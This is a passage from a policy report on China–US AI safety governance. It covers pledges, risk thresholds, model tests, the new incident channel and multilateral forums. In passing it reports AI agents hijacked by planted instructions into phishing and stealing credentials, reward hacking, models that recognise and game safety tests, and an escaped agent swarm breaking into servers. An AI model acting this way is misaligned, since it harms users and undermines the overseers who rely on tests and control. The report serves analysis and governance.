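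In July 2025 CnAISDA released a revised version of the Chinese pledge. The sixth commitment now covered preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but no longer mentioned agents or embodied AI. The revision also added a seventh commitment, to take part in international discussions on AI safety. Concordia AI noted that the revised text still did not define frontier risks.

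It is unclear whether DeepSeek endorsed the revision. The pledge's website listed DeepSeek among the original 17 companies, alongside five new ones, including Vivo and ZTE, but AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both accounts could be right if the website combines the signatories of the two versions. The site also summarised 43 ways companies were carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any one company did.

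In February 2026, 13 companies signed a further pledge on the safety of AI agents. Outsiders will find it just as hard to check unless the signatories publish test results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. None of the nine developers in the index scored above C- on existential safety.

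The index is a poor way to compare actual behaviour. Seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. A company that tests carefully but publishes little could therefore get a low grade.

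### The Shanghai framework and its thresholds

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is more specific than the pledges. Besides the dangers on the Beijing red-lines list, it covers persuasion and manipulation, collusion between AI systems, and AI that carries out AI research without adequate control. For each risk, developers consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then compare test results with a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk.

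| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control how people use the model |
| Red | Above the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The framework ties the term "red line" to a measurement and a response, which the Beijing signers had left for later work. But it is a guideline that no regulator enforces. The people who wrote it also chose the tests and set the thresholds, so a different laboratory could put the same model in a different zone.

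In the first round of tests, none of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached it for persuasion, and some reasoning models did so for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, so those results should not count as passes.

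The testers used the same framework for Chinese and foreign models, and ran some evaluations with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Common tools make it easier for another laboratory to repeat a test, though the laboratories must still agree on the questions and scoring. In February, the Shanghai team published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), explaining that rapid progress in AI required frequent reassessment.

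### What tests have found

Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors leading Chinese and foreign models in four areas of risk. It gives each model a risk index that combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of results for the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest index rose in all four areas over the previous year: 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

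These figures describe the riskiest models rather than typical ones. Concordia AI used a cumulative maximum, the highest score any model had reached so far. This measure can never fall, and one badly protected model can raise it even if every other developer improves.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This may be because developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and easily check whether it does, while it is harder to test whether a model will stay honest and accept correction when it works alone. The report also covers American models, so Chinese developers' priorities cannot fully explain the result.

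Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The indices can rise even though misuse safeguards have improved, because dangerous abilities can grow faster than protections. But if Concordia AI did not score the older models in the same way as the new ones, part of the rise could come from the new method.

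#### DeepSeek's agents and the American tests

The best-known American assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek models in September 2025. In one experiment, AI agents doing ordinary tasks in a simulated environment encountered malicious instructions designed to divert them. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on the American frontier models tested. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The jailbreak result that Anthropic cited came from the same assessment.

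The ratio does not show how often the agents failed. A rate 12 times as high could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email. The experiment tested how well the agents resisted hijacking, so it does not show how likely DeepSeek's models are to deceive people or seek control on their own.

CAISI made the comparison easier for DeepSeek by using what it considered the company's most secure model, but other differences favoured the American developers. GPT-5, one of the American models, came out a little over two months after R1-0528. Most of the American models were also closed, so their developers could add protections outside the model itself. The results are therefore more useful to a customer choosing between the products as sold than for judging how carefully each developer trained its model.

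CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so Chinese readers may suspect its motives. But 2025 results from Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, partly support CAISI's findings. Concordia found consistently low risk in OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models had early spikes in risk. The Chinese models' cyberattack risk later fell, so CAISI's figures for R1-0528 may not apply to DeepSeek's newer models.

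A more recent test by SaferAI found a similar gap in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. The test again compared an open-weight model with closed ones, whose developers can block a dangerous user. The safety gap matters for the public, but it comes from the decision to release the weights as well as from how Z.ai trained the model.

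A fairer test of Chinese developers would compare their open-weight models with American open-weight models of similar age and ability. Testers would run both on their own computers, first with the original safeguards and then after trying to remove them. This would separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of open weights.

### Precautions in 2026

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Z.ai worked with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3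 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the model was available to download by 22 October.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Two weeks gives defenders little time to install patches. The published scores may be useful for longer, because outsiders can rerun the tests on the weights to check Z.ai's figures.

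Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including from the environments where the model practised tasks. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Someone who downloads the model could still train it in hacking, but would need data, computing power and expertise. Safeguards that only teach a model to refuse are usually easier to remove.

Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability, but this limit is relative, because the company can still match the best model already available. If another company releases a more dangerous open model, Moonshot's limit rises. A threshold based on what attackers could do with the model would not depend on other companies' releases.

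ByteDance has set up a new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in its October newsletter. The department's importance will depend on whether it can delay or block a product's release. The newsletter also covered how DeepSeek tries to prevent "reward hacking", in which an AI agent earns a high score without properly doing its task. Developers already encounter this form of misalignment in ordinary training, so they have a commercial reason to fund work on preventing it.

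These steps may be exceptions. When Alvin Wang Graylin visited WAIC in July, he found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as regulatory compliance. He also found that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came after his visit, but both companies' precautions concerned hacking, so they do not contradict his finding about loss of control.

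Several people told Graylin that US chip limits make safety worse, because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. They also have other reasons to want the chips, so their claim would be more convincing if companies published what share of their computing power they spend on safety tests and how that share changes when they get more chips.

### The argument over open weights

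Chinese supporters of open-weight release say its main benefits are access and independence. A hospital or company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if a foreign supplier withdraws its service, as Anthropic had to do in June. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who introduced CnAISDA to foreign audiences, also defends open models on safety grounds. She accepts that they may be easier to misuse but argues that their transparency helps people find problems. Moonshot similarly says that open models let more organisations check their own software, including older systems that receive little attention.

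The Hugging Face incident gave supporters of open models a concrete example. According to Graylin and colleagues, an American proprietary model refused to help defend against the attack, and GLM-5.2 was available instead. A safeguard that blocks hacking instructions can also block a defender who needs to understand an attack. The incident shows the value of having an alternative in an emergency, but not whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

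The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. The Jamestown Foundation writes that open-weight models help build a wider market for Chinese AI chips and bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models more closed for business reasons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* questions whether the companies' ways of making money from open models will last. If those fail, commercial pressure could lead Chinese companies to close their models before any safety rule requires it.

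The main objection is that a developer cannot enforce safeguards on someone else's computer. CnAISDA acknowledges this problem in its founding document, which calls for the means to curb the "distribution and operation" (分发和运营) of dangerous models. For an open-weight model, those curbs would have to come before release.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a way to decide when to intervene. They see no urgent need to regulate open models but warn that this could change after a jump in capability. In their view, China lacks good ways to assess such models, track their spread or detect back doors in foreign ones. According to AI Safety in China, they want a permanent risk assessment centre that brings together companies, safety experts and regulators. It would apply three tiers:

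- Limited risk: the model has low capability, or few people can obtain it.
- Medium risk: the model has both civilian and harmful uses, but its spread is controllable.
- High risk: the model is highly capable and would pose a serious threat in malicious hands.

Liao and Zhang's top tier differs from Moonshot's standard because it could include a model that only matched an existing open model at hacking, even though releasing it would not advance the frontier. Moonshot could reply that withholding the model would achieve little, because attackers could use the existing one. That reply is strong if the two models are interchangeable, but weaker if the new one is cheaper, easier to run or harder to monitor, since more people could then carry out the same attack.

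China already has a procedure that could support such tiers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration under the draft export controls of October 2026 for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Registration covers who will receive the technology and for what purpose. To use it as a safety check, officials would also need to ask what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

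## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Registration under China's draft export controls notifies the Chinese government of what a Chinese company is about to release, but gives the US government no information. The Chinese government also has no reliable way to find out about an accident in an American laboratory. The two governments have held official talks on AI risks since May 2024. By late November 2026, they had agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

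### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised that they needed formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons lab, describes the outcomes as modest.

According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent a delegation of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

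Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the CAC, the science and industry ministries and the state's economic planner played supporting roles. It suggests that China saw the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. A polite meeting without results could therefore have satisfied Beijing but disappointed Washington.

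The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The chip dispute was thus part of the official talks from the beginning. Neither government announced a joint commitment.

The one concrete result came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covers just the final decision, so an AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend a launch to a leader with only minutes to respond. It also includes no way to verify compliance, but it gave later negotiators wording that both presidents had already accepted.

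The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration in January 2025, as did the State Department post that had helped run it. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, two years passed without formal talks on AI risks. Some Chinese experts wanted to resume them. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference the following month.

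### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue. It did not say what the dialogue would cover.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that talks on "AI protocols" would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He ranked the talks among the visit's three most important achievements. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had sounded open to a wider agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Both approaches would cover a criminal gang obtaining a model capable of hacking, but Xie's better fits the case of a company losing control of its own system.

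Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin. Meanwhile, the two governments quarrelled over distillation and possible sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Expectations for the first meeting were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, who thought the two sides might agree on basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

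On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent declared the dialogue established and said it might meet again in two months. Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not say how it would work.

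Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI discussion within a round of trade talks and described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, Chinese people close to the negotiations explained why so little came out of the meeting. They said that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

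Since Geneva, responsibility for the talks had moved from security and foreign policy officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. Bessent and He have regular contact and direct access to their presidents, which should help them reach agreements. But any trade dispute could now disrupt the AI talks, and neither man runs an agency that tests models.

### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' statements on AI were almost identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

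| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement, however, kept "AI". Scientists such as Zeng Yi use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a reader who took the American term literally could think the channel covered only machines that do not yet exist. The two governments could avoid this confusion by defining an incident without using either term.

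Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and channel among the eight outcomes. It separately reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident with an AI-controlled drone could fall under either arrangement, and the published summaries do not specify which one officials should use.

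The AI passages in both statements also leave out testing, risk thresholds, chips and open-weight models. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the two sides to use the channel, or what they would tell each other.

*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

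Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This matters because the Geneva channel ended with the administration that had created it.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

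Bessent gave a fuller agenda in a New York speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Six days later, the US government announced the remote-access chip rule.

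Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The last phrase shows that Xi's concerns include control of the technology itself.

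In the same account, Trump proposes more cooperation on "agricultural products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". The Chinese text uses Trump's term (超级智能) for his remarks and the ordinary word for AI (人工智能) for Xi's. There, Xi treats AI as a risk to manage, while Trump lists it with agriculture and energy as an area of business. This is Beijing's summary of Trump's remarks, so some of the contrast may come from Beijing.

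Trump's public remarks were consistent with it, however. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. An incident channel is compatible with that position because it does not restrict what developers build, but a shared threshold at which they had to stop would conflict with it. Xi's call for human control fits such a threshold more easily, but he did not propose one.

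#### Two reported agreements

After the summit, American officials described two further agreements on AI, the first on military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations.

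A small drone that chose and attacked a target by itself would break a rule about any military decision, but possibly not one about major operations. The word "involved" is also weak, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's list of 100 targets in a minute. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

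The second reported agreement was on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what that meant. The site is a weak source for the exact words. Even if it quotes him correctly, Trump was describing a shared attitude that is too vague for a developer to act on.

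| Claim about the meeting | Who made it | In the Chinese account? |
|---|---|---|
| AI should remain under human control | Xi | Yes |
| The two countries should cooperate on "super intelligence" | Trump, as Xinhua reports | Yes |
| The two sides will draw up an action plan for strategic stability | Both | Yes |
| Humans should take part in military decisions | Bessent | No |
| There should be "minimum guardrails" | Trump | No |

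Bessent may be right despite China's silence, because Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that his officials did not want to publish before the military had considered it. But a promise that one side describes on television is weaker than the Lima understanding, which both presidents affirmed. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's version, the promise would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to conventional warfare.

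### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. According to Beijing Daily, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. A week later, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

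The two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange. Bessent had said that it would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to "a new Shenzhen dialogue" when summarizing his speech. In an hour that also had to cover tariffs, Taiwan and Iran, the presidents would have had little time to compare test methods, though their officials may have met separately.

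Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda for their meeting is mostly trade, and Reuters expects them to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The truce will expire on 10 January 2027, according to Michelle Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda. The two leaders could use the action plan from Shenzhen to record details of the AI channel, but neither government has said that they will.

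Abiri thinks the two countries should go beyond exchanging views and next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to a shared standard, and also to the kind of rule Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

### How an incident channel would work

Lim and Kok write that an autonomous swarm of 700 agents carried out the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. If a similar swarm got into the servers of a Chinese cloud company, the company's engineers would see hundreds of coordinated break-ins from American addresses. They could not easily tell whether the cause was an intelligence agency, a criminal gang or a failed experiment, and Chinese officials might retaliate for an attack nobody had ordered.

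A useful channel would have to work quickly through several steps:

1. The American developer notices that its agents have escaped and informs its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. A designated American office tells its Chinese counterpart when the agents escaped, which systems they have reached, whether anyone ordered the attack and how to block them.
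4. The Chinese office compares this with what the cloud company has seen, and replies.

The governments have settled very little of this in public.

| Question | What officials have said | What Chinese experts and media propose |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | A serious incident; Bessent's September proposal covered threats to national security | Agreed definitions of "major risk" and serious loss of control |
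| Who sends it? | Either side, about its own models; no office named | Designated contact points |
| What does it contain, and how soon? | "Prompt" warnings | A list of information to share and a deadline |
| What if one side stays silent? | Nothing | Agreed consequences |

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre CISS proposed the contact points, and also wants a common system for classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies. The other proposals come from the account Yuyuan Tantian, which argues that without notices the two countries cannot build up the record of cases they need to learn how the risks develop. TC260's 2025 guide to grading AI incidents could give the Chinese side a starting point, but the two governments would still need to match its grades to American ones.

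If the trigger is too low, the office will receive so many reports of ordinary software failures that it may miss the important one, but if it is too high, each government can decide that an embarrassing accident does not qualify. A list of specific events, such as an agent breaking into systems in the other country, would leave governments less room to do this than a phrase like "threat to national security".

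#### Reasons to hold back

Both governments have reasons to stay silent. A notice would reveal that a company had lost control of a system, and perhaps that it had a more capable model than its rivals knew. If the notice explained how the agents got in, the other side could use the same flaw before anyone fixed it. Chinese officials could fear that Washington would cite a report about a Chinese model to justify new restrictions. An American company might worry about lawsuits, or about a ban like the one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

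The receiving government might not believe the notice either, because a state that had attacked on purpose could blame a runaway agent. Evidence that the other side could check, such as records of the agent's instructions, would make a notice more credible but reveal still more about the model.

Companies are likely to learn of a problem first, yet Lim and Kok say the plan lacks private-sector involvement. If a developer waits three days to tell its government, even a good hotline will deliver the warning three days late. Open-weight models create another gap. Bessent wants each side to report on its own models, but if criminals in a third country download and modify a Chinese model, Beijing may know no more about it than Washington.

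Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel would need someone on duty with the authority to answer, and EconoTimes notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it.

Sun is nevertheless hopeful because the mechanism requires each side to accept that both countries are vulnerable, but does not require strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the two sides could easily set it up but doubts whether they will use it effectively. Sun's argument is strongest for accidents that both governments would soon notice. It is weaker for an accident inside a secret military project, because the responsible government might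 try to conceal it.

The two sides could test the channel before they need it. They could exchange notices about an invented incident and time each step, without revealing anything about a real model.

### What Chinese experts asked for in May

Around the time of the Beijing summit, AI Safety in China collected the views of several Chinese experts on what the talks should do. None of them speaks for the government, though one of the articles came from CICIR, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security.

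Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed that the talks focus on risks the two countries clearly share, such as cyberattacks and biological threats from non-state actors. She also warned that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She suggested technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on imagined incidents, discussions of terminology and a channel for communicating about real incidents. By mid-November, the governments had agreed on the communication channel, and Bessent had promised an exchange on testing.

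Sun, her colleague at CISS, would extend the Lima understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and turn it into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. For example, they might allow AI to filter sensor data but not to transmit a launch order. Sun also wants cooperation on a much longer list of civilian matters than Xiao does, from runaway agents and deepfakes to employment and public health.

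Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sets the clearest conditions, the first of which is reciprocity. She supports mutual exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Her position conflicts with Chris McGuire's recommendation that Washington write the rules it thinks best and push China to adopt them.

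Cai objects to who writes the rules, which would not rule out American methods that China has helped to revise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British testing software by choice. A joint test could work the same way if each side contributed questions and ran the whole set on its own models. An American demand to inspect Chinese models without letting China inspect American ones would not meet her condition, however good the test was.

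Cai's second condition is that the talks be limited to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. She warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security matters. Her warning now applies to Beijing too, since its October draft would require licences for open releases of listed AI technology.

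The third is openness to other countries, especially in the Global South. CICIR puts more weight on China and the United States, arguing that only they have the capacity, resources and influence to lead the world towards effective governance. It cites the Mythos model as a sign of how fast the risks are growing, and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The two views are compatible if Washington and Beijing draft proposals and then let other countries change them, but not if they agree on rules in private and expect everyone else to follow.

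After the Washington summit, a commentary published by China Economic Net, a state-run site, combined several of these wishes, calling for the dialogue to cover the limits on AI's use, whether systems can be controlled, malicious use and emergencies. It also criticised technology and trade barriers, which it said raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. The experts in May had mostly kept safety separate from such complaints.

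### American doubts about Chinese intentions

Many American supporters of talks, including McGuire, doubt that Beijing wants them for the sake of safety. Geopolitechs' account of the Geneva meeting gives this view some support, because a government that values talks mainly for their effect on the wider relationship may not care much about their technical results. The talks could still make progress, though. If Beijing wants stable relations, it has a reason to make an incident channel work, since a misunderstood cyberattack would damage those relations.

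The distillation dispute makes trust harder. In their September advisory, the three US agencies wrote that the Chinese companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation "groundless". An American official who believes the advisory will wonder whether Beijing would be honest about an incident at one of those companies.

Even Americans who want more caution worry about falling behind. Lim and Kok report that on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety. He also warned in it that everyone, not just Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, says China sees this "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. He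 expects cooperation to continue only on certain common interests.

Brookings lists several issues the two governments still have to address: who takes part, how to treat open-source models, whether China gets access to American models, how the talks relate to chip controls, and how to bring in other countries. The participants are probably the easiest to change. If the United States sent staff from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and China sent people from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, they could at least compare how they test the same open-weight model. This would show whether each side was willing to share its methods, though it would not reveal either government's motives.

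## Multilateral routes: scientific consensus, the United Nations, WAICO and technical standards bodies

Outside the government talks, researchers, companies and standards writers from China and the United States already compare ways of testing AI through scientific reports, summits, United Nations bodies and technical committees. China has also added an international organisation of its own. None of these routes yet requires a developer to test a model or withhold one from release.

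| Route | What it produces | Who takes part | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A regular review of the evidence | Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations | None |
| Singapore Consensus | A list of research priorities | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | A statement on frontier risks | Governments, including China and the United States | Political only |
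| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assessments and debate | 40 experts; all UN members | None |
| WAICO | Training, technology projects and policy exchange | 38 founding members, with no major Western democracy | A treaty, for countries that ratify it |
| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | Technical standards | National standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Agreed definitions | Scholars and former officials | None |

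### What scientists from both countries agree on

The International AI Safety Report exists because governments at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared account of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. China nominated a member of the advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served as senior advisers. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

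The printed list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report, but no Chinese developer did. The report therefore has weaker links to the American government and Chinese industry than to the Chinese government and American industry.

Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This is a problem for common tests, since two laboratories could follow the same procedure and both miss a dangerous ability.

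The report has nevertheless given Chinese and American experts a common way to sort risks. In September 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre proposed organising the US–China dialogue around its three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. She described malicious use as misuse by "nonstate actors", which is narrower than the report's category, since Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. Xiao's version is easier for the two governments to discuss because it excludes groups linked to them.

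The Singapore Consensus is more useful as a guide to what the two countries could share. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) set out the results in July, and its third lead writer was from Concordia AI. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Concordia AI's Brian Tse.

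The document describes some safety work as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors lose little by sharing it. The comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. The contributors thought rivals could cooperate on several things:

- Tests and thresholds. Companies and governments could share carefully defined risk thresholds and some methods for evaluating risk. The contributors also want harder tests of hacking ability, and tests of open-weight models after someone has deliberately retrained them to do harm.
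- Safeguards. Developers could use shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data. Researchers could also work on making models lose dangerous knowledge in a way that later training cannot easily reverse.
- Incident reports. The priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.
- Verification. Special features in chips might let a company or state prove that it was keeping a promise without revealing its trade secrets.

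The contributors made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The aircraft comparison is also limited because a method for preventing crashes does not help anyone cause them, whereas a demanding hacking test can help a developer build a better hacking model. Sharing a filter for training data is therefore less risky than sharing a full set of cyberattack tasks.

The contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes also took part, but nobody from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is listed. All of them contributed as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

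The scientific statements also share contributors. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, all helped with both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. Because the same four people took part in all three, their repeated agreement counts as one agreement. The industry engineers and CAICT staff who joined them in Singapore are better evidence that the ideas have spread.

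A second problem is how quickly AI capabilities change. The International AI Safety Report came out two months before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. By July, Casper and Mindermann were reporting that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They also reported that scientists broadly expected similar hacking abilities to spread within months, partly through open models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

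### From Bletchley to Xi's speech in Shanghai

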